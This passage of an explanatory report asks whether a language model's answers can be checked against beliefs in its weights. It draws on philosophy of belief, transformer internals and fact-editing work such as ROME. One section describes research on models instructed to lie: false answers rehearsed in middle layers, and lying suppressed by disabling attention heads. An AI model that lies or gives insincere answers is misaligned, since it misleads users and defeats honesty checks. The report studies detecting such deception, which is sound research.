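# Whether a language model's answers can be checked against beliefs encoded in its weights

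## Answers, weights, activations and beliefs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text should come next. Training on a vast body of writing sets the program's weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns any input into an output. A trained model can answer questions about geography or chemistry although nobody typed the answers in. Anything it has learned about the capital of Australia is stored in its weights, and most of the weights that are relevant to Australia are also relevant to many other things. This is called distributed encoding.

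People ordinarily judge a model's answers against facts about the world, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Judging whether an answer is honest requires comparing it with what the model has encoded. Someone who repeats a mistake in good faith is not lying, and the same is true of a model, if "lying" applies to models at all. The check involves recording the answer, obtaining a readout (an estimate, based on the model's internals or behaviour, of what it has encoded on that point), and seeing whether the two agree. Nearly all the technical and philosophical difficulty is in obtaining the readout.

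### From a question to an answer

Most large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) presents as the standard architecture. A transformer is a kind of neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple units joined by connections, each with its own weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer.

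When a user types "What is the capital of Australia?", the software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this point the vector for "capital" is the same whether the text is about cities or money. The vectors then pass through the model's layers, each of which has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part adds information from earlier positions to the vector at each position, mostly from those that matter in context, so the vector at "Australia" can take in information from "capital of". The feed-forward part then processes each position separately.

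Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its own contribution:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector as it enters layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m_{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward part adds. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Later work credits this way of describing transformers to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, so it is the main channel between early layers and late ones.

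After the last layer the model converts the stream into a prediction. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the final vector, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. "Canberra" (or its first fragment) should get the highest probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one.

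*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model of the widely used Llama design, with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. If the question about Australia is seven tokens long, a single pass produces about 900,000 values in the residual stream alone. The model predicts the next token from the last position, because only that position has access to the entire question.

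Those 900,000 values are activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text. The intermediate results inside the attention and feed-forward parts are also activations. Changing one word of the question changes the activations, and they are gone once the conversation closes. The weights are the same for every question until somebody trains the model further.

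Post-training is one reason why a model's answer might differ from a fact encoded in its weights. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it in post-training to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using sample conversations and responses that people have ranked. The people ranking responses do not see what the weights encode, so a reply they rank highly may not agree with it.

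### Four ways to answer one question

A perfect readout would show whether the model has encoded Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital. The model could answer with either city, regardless of which one it has encoded.

| The model has encoded | The model answers | Answer against the facts | Answer against the readout | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Right | Agree | Sincere and correct |
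| Sydney | Sydney | Wrong | Agree | Honest error |
| Canberra | Sydney | Wrong | Disagree | A lie, if intended |
| Sydney | Canberra | Right | Disagree | True but insincere |

The honest error and the lie are the same answer, "Sydney", so a fact-checker would mark both wrong and could not tell them apart. They differ in what the model has encoded about Australia's capital. The true but insincere answer is even easier to miss. A model that has encoded Sydney as the capital and has instructions to mislead might well answer "Canberra", which a fact-checker would mark correct.

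The readout also doesn't explain why an answer differs from what the model has encoded. If a model has encoded Canberra as Australia's capital but answers Sydney, the user may have asked for fiction, or recall may have failed on that occasion. Calling the answer a lie adds a claim about intention, and the comparison alone provides no evidence of intention.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) separates lying from hallucination, the usual term for a model's unintended falsehoods. Its hallucination rate is one minus the probability of a correct answer when the model gets a plain question. Its lying rate is one minus that probability when the model has been given a reason to deceive, such as an instruction to lie. Both rates come from comparing answers with the facts. This comparison can measure lying in the experiment because the researchers supply the motive and assume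 that the model has the true answer, but nobody can count on either condition outside the laboratory.

Evidence can support the assumption that the model has the true answer, at least for a group of questions. In one test, Huan and colleagues used questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. They then switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. The rate of false answers fell to the level for plain questions, even though the model was still told to lie. This is hard to explain unless the correct answers were already in the weights.

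Activations recorded just before the model lies are harder to interpret. The researchers entered "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and applied the final conversion into words early, to the residual stream partway through the layers. At the formatting tokens just before the reply, the middle and late layers yielded "Sydney" and "Melbourne". Huan and colleagues interpret this as the model rehearsing possible lies. If an observer took those words as a readout of what the model had encoded, the readout would be Sydney and the answer might well be Sydney too, so the observer would mistake a deliberate falsehood for an honest error. What the network computes on the way to its next word is different from what it has encoded about Australia. Philosophers drew a similar distinction long before language models existed.

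### Standing beliefs and occurrent judgements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. Harry rarely thinks about them, but it would be odd to say that the opinion lapses whenever Harry thinks about something else. This lasting opinion is a standing belief. When Harry does think that plaid ties are hideous, that is an occurrent judgement, which ends as soon as Harry's attention moves on. A common view, also described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that a standing belief is stored content and an occurrent belief is the same content in active use.

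The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network's occurrent attitudes would be found in its activations and its standing attitudes in its weights. (Chalmers calls standing attitudes "dispositional", but this report uses "standing" to avoid confusion with a theory of belief discussed below.) The suggestion fits well with how language models work, because a standing belief has to outlast any one conversation, and the weights are what remains between conversations.

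This picture also explains why the check is awkward. It implies that whether a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia depends on its weights, but many readouts start from activations, which depend on both the weights and the prompt. These readouts include probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to tell true statements from false ones. A prompt that asks for a lie will affect the activations, so anyone looking for the standing belief has to work out which part of the reading comes from the weights and which from the request.

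The weights may also contain no definite belief to find. The suggestion assumes that something in them corresponds to one belief rather than another, which the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon disputed for networks with distributed encoding as early as 1990. Models also often change their answer when the wording of a question changes. Chalmers's treatment of this seems sensible. If a model gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded, that suggests a false belief. If its answer changes with the prompt, the model is making different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. The table of four cases has no row for such a model, whose answer of "Sydney" would be neither an honest error nor a lie because the model has no settled view.

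### A log of everything a model believes

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a challenge for interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms what AI systems are doing. A thought logger would take the computational facts about an AI system, plus relevant facts about its surroundings where needed, and produce a running list of the system's beliefs, goals and subjective probabilities. The paper's sample log, for a chess program, lists the goal of winning the game, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move, followed by the move itself. If a language model had such a log, an answer could be checked against the beliefs listed there.

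A complete log of a model's beliefs is out of reach because a system that believes some proposition p arguably also believes "p or q" for any q. A model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia would then also believe that Canberra is the capital or seven is even, and so on without end. The same problem arises for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who believes there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody thinks each of these beliefs is stored separately in the head. A usual reply is that people store the first belief and can quickly derive the others, but "quickly" is a matter of degree, so the boundary of what someone believes is somewhat vague.

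Chalmers suggests ways to shorten the list. A logger could record only occurrent judgements or only the most significant attitudes, or it could search for attitudes that meet a stated criterion. Checking an answer requires only a search. The question about Australia specifies the proposition in advance, so the logger can ignore the infinitely many idle disjunctions.

A harder requirement is that each entry in the log must give the attitude as well as the content. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and that even a whole proposition could be a goal, a belief or a mere supposition. In the Australian experiment, "Sydney" appeared in the middle layers, but this doesn't show that the model represented the proposition that Sydney is the capital. Even if it did, it could have represented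 that proposition as something to assert without believing it. Chalmers wrote in 2025 that no broad and reliable technique for thought logging existed. One reason for hope is that researchers can inspect nearly everything in an artificial network, which nobody can do with a brain.

### What would count as a belief

How to fill in the log depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have three main answers that matter here.

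On the representational account, believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia means having an internal state that represents that proposition and plays the right part in thinking. The state must be available for drawing conclusions and making plans, not merely present.

On the dispositional account, believing a claim means being disposed to act and react as if it were true: to agree with it when asked, rely on it when planning, and show surprise at evidence against it. Internal processes matter only because they produce this pattern of behavior. Concealed opinions are a problem for this account.

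On the interpretationist account, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, along with suitable other beliefs and desires, makes good sense of what it does. Two incompatible interpretations may sometimes make equally good sense of its behavior, and then there may be no fact about which is correct.

A representationalist would check an answer against the model's internals. Someone who holds either of the other two views can check it against the model's behaviour, but the answer is itself a small part of that behaviour, so it has to be compared with everything else the model does or would do.

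The objection that beliefs are mental states and language models have no minds underlies all three. Chalmers avoids it by using what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which are states that represent the world as being some way, or aim at making it some way, and don't require consciousness or a mind. A thermostat has such attitudes because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Chalmers takes a similar approach in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* with "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. Millière and Buckner see the generalized attitudes as a middle path between denying that models have beliefs and taking the attribution at face value.

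*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that an inferred belief helps to predict the outputs of highly capable models, and that across models this predictability broadly rises with capability. This is a reason to keep using the word "belief" in its looser sense, but it leaves open whether the inferred belief corresponds to any one thing in the weights.

The thermostat also shows how little the generalized notion of belief requires. Unless a wire is broken, a thermostat that registers 60 degrees turns the heating on, and it cannot register one temperature and act on another. To check a model's answers against its beliefs, we need a state that can differ from the answer, such as weights that encode Canberra as Australia's capital when the model answers Sydney.

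## The argument that distributed weights hold no separate beliefs

A belief that an answer could be checked against would have to concern one proposition, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and not everything a model has learned about Australia. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that networks with distributed encoding contain no such beliefs. They were writing about human memory and their example networks are tiny, but their argument depends on how a network stores information, and language models also spread each fact over many weights.

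Ramsey and colleagues target folk psychology, or common-sense psychology, the everyday habit of explaining people by what they believe and want. They treat it as a theory and beliefs as among the things it posits. A theory can be replaced without giving up the things it posits. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but later astronomers still accepted that planets exist. Chemists who gave up the theory of phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped from burning things, concluded that there was no phlogiston. Eliminativism about belief is the view that beliefs, like phlogiston, do not exist. To decide whether a posit survives, Ramsey and colleagues look for something in the new theory that could be the same thing under another name, and they admit that the result is a judgement call.

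### What common sense expects of a belief

On their account, the common-sense view is that beliefs are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour. They call these claims propositional modularity. A state is semantically interpretable if it has a content, such as that the car keys are in the refrigerator. It is functionally discrete if it can appear, disappear, have effects or stay inactive independently of the others.

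Ramsey and colleagues give the example of Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Nobody finds this story incoherent. They allow that Henry could not have had the belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, and that learning where the keys are usually brings other beliefs with it. They claim only that he can lose one belief and keep that background. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, fairly points out that people probably lose beliefs in small clusters. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something and that nobody can ring him.

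The example of Inspector Clouseau, the film detective, makes the causal part clearer. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about which he relied on, and one belief can lead him to the conclusion while the other plays no part. Lying requires a similar independence, because a liar who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia must still believe that it is Canberra.

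Most earlier models of memory were built to store beliefs separately. In a semantic network, a type of model from around 1970, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete the node for one proposition and leave the rest alone. A search of the network can also finish without reaching the node for "Cats have paws", and then that memory plays no part in the result.

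### Sixteen sentences in 73 numbers

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which sorts sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish into true and false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units (those between input and output) and one output unit. Each sentence enters as a string of sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property. These are five of the sixteen:

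| Sentence | Animal code | Property code | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | 1 (true) |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | 0 (false) |

The network computes its output $y$ in two steps:

$$h_j = f\Big(b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_{ij}x_i\Big), \qquad y = f\Big(c + \sum_{j=1}^{4} v_j h_j\Big)$$

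Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th digit of the code, $h_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ and $v_j$ are weights, and $f$ is the fixed function that each unit applies. The biases $b_j$ and $c$ are constants that the units add to their totals. The network has 73 adjustable numbers: 64 weights into the hidden units, four hidden biases, four weights into the output unit and one output bias.

The researchers set these numbers by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the network and slightly adjusts every weight and bias to reduce it. They stopped when every true sentence scored above 0.9 and every false one below 0.1. By then, Network A had in some sense stored which of the sixteen sentences were true.

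Of the network's 73 numbers, 41 contribute to its answer for "Dogs have fur". The code for that sentence switches on eight input units with four weights each, which accounts for 32 of them. The other nine are further along in the network and contribute to every answer. "Cats have fur" also uses 41 numbers, 33 of which are the same. "Dogs have fins", which the network has to reject, uses 33 numbers, all of which also contribute to the answer "true" for "Dogs have fur".

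Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal part in the network's computation. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to any one answer, and each of them contributes to several other answers. Ramsey and colleagues caused some of this sharing by choosing overlapping codes for the sentences and using only four hidden units for sixteen sentences, too few for each sentence to have its own. But the networks only had to illustrate a type of storage, so it doesn't matter that they were designed this way.

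Network A also gave correct answers to sentences outside its training. It accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". Training had left out five of the 21 possible sentences about three animals and seven properties, and the paper gives results for these two. This is weak evidence of generalisation, but it is enough to answer critics who said that such networks could not generalise at all. It also makes it less natural to think of the network's beliefs as a stored list, because nobody entered "Cats have legs" and the answer comes from the same weights as the answers about dogs. Anyone listing Network A's beliefs would have to decide whether it believed that cats have legs before anybody asked.

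### Adding one sentence

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra sentence would add one node. The differences between Networks A and B were many and widespread, and they did not correspond to the one proposition that only B had.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because two networks that learn the same sentences from different random starting weights can also end up with very different weights. The paper does not include such a pair, so it is unclear how much of the difference between A and B came from the sentence about fish eggs.

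That uncertainty does not affect a related point, which Ramsey and colleagues credit to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Networks A and B both encode that dogs have fur, and so would any number of others trained on a few more or fewer sentences. Yet their weights and biases may share no feature that distinguishes them from networks that don't encode this fact. We ordinarily take people who believe that dogs have fur to be a real psychological group, about whom we can generalise. If networks that encode the same fact share no such feature, someone who finds the pattern for a belief in one network may not be able to use it to find that belief in another.

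### What the argument does and does not claim

The conclusion is that if the best account of human belief and memory is a certain type of network model, then beliefs as common sense conceives of them do not exist. The model must encode information in a widely distributed way, and its individual hidden units must have no natural interpretation as symbols. It must also be a theory of thinking itself, not merely of the machinery on which thinking runs.

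Ramsey and colleagues do not try to show that the "if" part is true, and in 1990 they thought it was too early to tell. They expected some readers to argue in reverse that, because people plainly have beliefs, these networks must be wrong about people. Critics also objected that such networks would never scale up to thousands of propositions, or that a person can learn where his keys are in a moment, while a network would need massive retraining. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these objections, if correct, would make the "if" part false but would not refute the conditional.

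The complaint about scale looks dated now that there are language models, but the argument does not automatically apply to them. Their encoding is distributed, and many of their individual units have no obvious meaning. The condition about theories of thinking is harder to apply, because Network A was a proposed model of human memory, whereas a language model is itself the thing whose beliefs are in question. Its weights could still turn out to be low-level machinery for a system that has separate beliefs at a higher level of description, just as a word processor handles sentences although no sentence is visible in the electronics.

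### Looking for a hidden code

Critics used a similar comparison against Ramsey and colleagues. A computer may scatter the parts of a stored sentence across its memory, making the sentence hard to find by inspection. Yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence alone. Networks might likewise store propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed.

Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden code is possible and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They reply that critics must show such a code is likely, because the mere possibility of one doesn't threaten the argument.

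Network B itself contains a small exception to the claim that each weight carries information about many propositions, though it is easy to miss when looking at the weights themselves. The code for "eggs" is 11001000, and the codes for the other seven properties all begin with 00. The eight weights leading from the input units for those first two digits therefore don't affect the other sixteen answers. Someone could reset these weights so that "Fish have eggs" produced exactly the same hidden activations as "Fish have legs", which the network rejects. Network B would then reject "Fish have eggs" too, and its other sixteen outputs would not change. This is close to what happened to Henry. But it depends on an accident of the input code, and the same change could alter the network's response to "Dogs have eggs", so the example reveals little about distributed storage in general.

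In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) tried to build a proper counterexample. They take the argument to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. Egan describes their network as very simple and says that a modeller can add or delete a single representation in it, even though that representation is distributed. A defender of the original argument can reply that whatever acts separately in such a network is not truly distributed. But if "distributed" comes to mean "not separable", the argument becomes true by definition, and whether any real network is distributed in that sense becomes an open question.

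Another suggestion was that a belief is a pattern of activation in the hidden units, since each sentence produces its own pattern. When "Dogs have fur" enters Network A, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. A network has at most one pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while processing that sentence. They also reject the proposal that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, arguing that such dispositions cannot act separately from one another.

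The reply about activations counts against standing beliefs but not occurrent judgements. Egan sees no reason to explain both in the same way in a network. Its standing beliefs may depend on its connection strengths and learning history, and its occurrent beliefs on its current activations. Chalmers later divided them the same way. Egan points out that older symbolic models had a similar difficulty, because they did not have a stored sentence for everything a person believes and had to treat the rest as dispositions.

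### Causes that nobody can point to

Ramsey and colleagues argue that because a network has no separate part for each proposition, the representation of a single proposition cannot cause anything in it. Egan's main objection is that this intermediate step follows only if a representation must be a separate, identifiable part to be a cause, which they do not argue for. A pattern spread over many weights could still have effects.

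Egan thinks it could do so even if that pattern never appeared in any law about networks. Causes at one level of description often look arbitrary at the level below. Egan's example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists rightly call the cause of the disease, although Egan says the complex structure that realises it is of no particular interest in biochemistry. The example is a poor one, because biochemists can identify the sickle-cell mutation exactly, as a change to one letter of the DNA that codes for part of haemoglobin, but the general point still holds. Nobody expects each belief to have its own cluster of neurons either, and few people conclude from this that beliefs do nothing.

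Egan also thinks that common sense assumes less about beliefs than the argument supposes. On this "minimalist" reading, people take beliefs to be internal states that have contents and cause behaviour, but share no view about how those states are built. By the age of six or seven, children are competent at explaining other people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, and they show no sign of holding any theory of mental storage. Proving common sense wrong would take something much stranger than distributed encoding, such as the discovery that Martian scientists were moving most human bodies by remote control, because those people's beliefs would then not be causing their movements.

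This convincingly defends the claim that a network can have beliefs, but it is less helpful in the Clouseau case. If the beliefs about the hotel and the train are spread over the same weights, both may be causes in Egan's sense, and it is still unclear what would make it true that only one of them was active.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test that does not require finding either belief. Under this test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies that the test fails when another belief could have led to the same result. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed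 and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly rule out the train belief as a cause. A researcher who deletes a fact from a network to see whether an answer depended on it faces the same problem if the network has a second route to that answer.

By then Stich had come to doubt eliminativism for a different reason. To conclude that there are no beliefs because common sense makes many mistakes about them, we need a theory of reference that specifies how many mistakes are too many. Stich no longer thought a correct theory of this kind existed for such cases, and suspected that "there are no beliefs" was neither true nor false. Chalmers sides with the defenders of belief. He holds that a network can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, and notes that Ramsey and colleagues take the contrary view.

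### Between a stored sentence and a lucky fit

The two positions described so far are that the weights hold a separate item for each belief, or that they hold nothing anyone can identify as a belief. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described an intermediate case, which he called tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) applies the idea to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

A program has explicit knowledge that Paris is the capital of France if it has a database containing that statement and looks it up when asked. At the other extreme, a system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever happens inside. This is a very weak condition, since a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". Tacit knowledge lies between the two. The system needs no written copy of the rule,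 but something inside it must correspond to the rule and cause the behaviour that the rule describes.

Budding explains Davies's conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". One condition is that the network's inputs and outputs have meaning, as words do. The main condition, causal systematicity, is that one internal mechanism leads from all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and another from all those about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin". A network that had memorised every sentence separately could give the same answers without such mechanisms. Intervening on the network would reveal the difference, because changing a shared mechanism would change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing one memorised connection would change only one answer.

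Davies added a condition on the inputs, called syntactic structure, which requires sentences about the same thing to share some physical feature that triggers the shared mechanism. He thought that networks with distributed encoding did not meet this condition. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had observed that a network's pattern for coffee in a cup differs from its pattern for coffee in a jar. The two patterns have a family resemblance but no common core. Davies reasoned that without a common feature, nothing guarantees a common mechanism, so such networks lack tacit knowledge. In later work, as Egan reports, he drew the eliminativist conclusion that a being with this architecture would not have beliefs.

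Budding replies that inputs need only resemble each other, not share an exact feature. Language models represent words of similar meaning by nearby vectors, so the same mechanism can process similar sentences. Budding may be conceding too much to Davies, because a transformer's starting vector for "coffee" is the same in every sentence. Sentences that repeat a word therefore share an exact feature at the input, and resemblance is needed only for sentences that make the same point in different words.

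Experiments are needed to find out whether shared mechanisms exist. Budding relies on work in which researchers edited a model's weights so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model's answers to reworded questions usually changed too, while most unrelated answers did not. If an edit could change everything a model says about the Eiffel Tower and nothing else, it would do to the network roughly what the nap did to Henry. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to change the answer to a reworded question or disturbed an unrelated fact. Other researchers also found that edits in different places worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that the original edits were made where the fact was stored.

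On some views, even a perfect result would not establish that a model has beliefs. A speaker can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it, and may use that knowledge only when forming sentences. By contrast, a belief about where the keys are can be used in any plan or inference that involves the keys. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge counts as belief and claims only that it helps explain what models do.

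### What would be left to compare an answer with

If Ramsey and colleagues are right and their argument applies to language models, there may be no separate belief for a readout to find, and better instruments would not solve that problem. Network A is an extreme case. To learn what it has encoded about dogs and fur, a researcher enters the sentence and looks at the output. That output is also the network's answer, so checking one against the other means comparing a number with itself. The hidden units offer no independent check, since the output is a fixed function of their four values. Although Network A can give a wrong answer, it therefore cannot give one that contradicts what it has encoded.

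The check does not require full propositional modularity. It needs something in the network that corresponds to Canberra's being the capital of Australia and stays the same when a prompt leads the model to say "Sydney". This could be a pattern spread over millions of weights, provided that somebody can identify it and distinguish it from what else the model has encoded about Australia. The model need not be able to forget that Canberra is the capital while forgetting nothing else, and there need not always be a fact about which of two beliefs led to a conclusion. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense might be enough.

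If Egan is right, a model could also have the belief when nobody can identify any such pattern. A readout of the internals would then miss the belief, and the only evidence of insincerity would be in the model's other behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recommend relying on behaviour for a related reason: they consider current methods of matching internal features to beliefs too fragile. Ramsey and colleagues left it to their critics to show that separate encoding is likely. A critic can look for it with pencil and paper in a network of 73 numbers, but looking for it in a language model takes experiments that change the weights and record which answers change.

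## How a transformer stores a fact in its weights and recalls it

Experiments that change a language model's weights and record which answers change usually use simple facts with three parts: a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (its location) and an object (Paris). A model that has learned this fact should continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". How separate the fact is from everything else in the weights depends on how the network produces "Paris" from that prompt.

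### From "Tower" to "Paris"

If each word is one token, the vector at "Tower" can include information from "Eiffel" but not from "is in", because attention draws only on earlier positions. The network therefore computes the same vector at "Tower" whether the rest of the sentence is about the tower's location or its designer.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises an account of recall that several earlier studies share. In a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", early attention layers first combine information from the subject's words at its last token, so that the vector at "Tower" represents the Eiffel Tower and not towers in general. Feed-forward layers then add what the model has learned about the subject, such as Paris, iron and the nineteenth century. Later, attention at the prompt's last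 token, "in", extracts the attribute that matches the relation and adds it to the residual stream at that position. The remaining layers turn it into a high score for "Paris".

The stages are not strict, since deeper layers can also supply facts at the positions of "is" and "in" when the relation comes after the subject, as it does here. But enrichment is the important stage for storage, because the weights must supply "Paris", which the words "The Eiffel Tower" do not mention.

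### Feed-forward layers as memories

A feed-forward layer has one set of weights leading into its hidden units and another leading out of them. Leaving out the constants, its contribution for an incoming vector $x$ is

$$m = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $k_i$ is the list of weights leading into hidden unit $i$, $v_i$ is the list of weights leading out of it, and $f$ is the fixed function the unit applies. The product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$. Each unit therefore works like an entry in a lookup table. If the input matches the key $k_i$, the layer adds the value $v_i$ to the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed this view in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). As Budding reports, they found keys that correlated with patterns people can recognise, such as television series, time ranges and the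 word "press".

If one unit's key matched the Eiffel Tower and its value favoured Paris, that unit would be much like a node in a semantic network. But storing every fact this way would be extravagant. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) treats a set of facts as a map from keys to values and proves a standard lower bound: the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to

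$$|K| \log |V|$$

where $|K|$ is the number of keys and $|V|$ the number of possible values. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes about 17 bits. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 numbers, a single hidden unit has 8,192 weights, half leading in and half leading out. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites several studies in which trained models stored facts at the best rate this bound allows, up to a constant factor. It is hard to see how they could do that with a private unit for each fact.

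*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the hidden units' outgoing weights as a single matrix $W$. In this account, a key $k$ is the pattern of activation across all the hidden units, and its value is the layer's output, $Wk$. One matrix can store many key-value pairs if $Wk$ is close to the right value for each key, and no hidden unit has to be dedicated to a particular fact.

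### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

To find out which part of a network recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing. They used GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, and ran each sentence three times. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle", the steps were:

1. Run the model normally and record all its activations.
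2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but reset one activation to its recorded value and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward contributions accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention contributions for 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject at its last token. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

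Tracing alone cannot establish where a fact is stored. The vector restored at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so the experiment shows that the information was there by then, but not which weights supplied it. The researchers therefore went on to change the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, replaces the matrix $W$ in one middle layer with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

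The key $k_*$ represents the subject. It is the hidden activation at the subject's last token, averaged over short random texts that end with the subject's name. Optimisation finds the new value $v_*$, a vector that makes the model give the new object when substituted for the layer's normal output. The optimisation also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower. The matrix $C$ describes how keys are typically distributed, as estimated from Wikipedia text. The formula makes the layer return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ while disturbing its other stored pairs as little as possible overall. The change has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector.

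On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. Ordinary further training on the new fact reached 99.6%, so this result is little evidence about how the model stores facts. The benchmark also could not reveal much damage to unrelated facts, because the unedited model got only 24.2% of those right. Meng and colleagues also built a harder test, CounterFact, from false statements that would not have appeared in a model's training data. On this test, ROME's edits carried over to reworded questions and mostly left other subjects unchanged, while rival methods did well on only one of these measures. Budding describes an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin. It changed more than one stock phrase, since the model's directions for walking to the tower then went past the Brandenburg Gate.

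### Three landmarks in two dimensions

A small example makes it clear when an edit of this kind affects other facts. Let $C$ be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let $k_*$ have length one. For any key $k$, the edited layer then returns

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + (k_* \cdot k)\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Every stored value moves by the same change, $v_* - Wk_*$, scaled by the overlap between its key and the edited key.

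Suppose that keys have two dimensions, and that a value's first number is support for Paris and its second is support for Rome. The memory is

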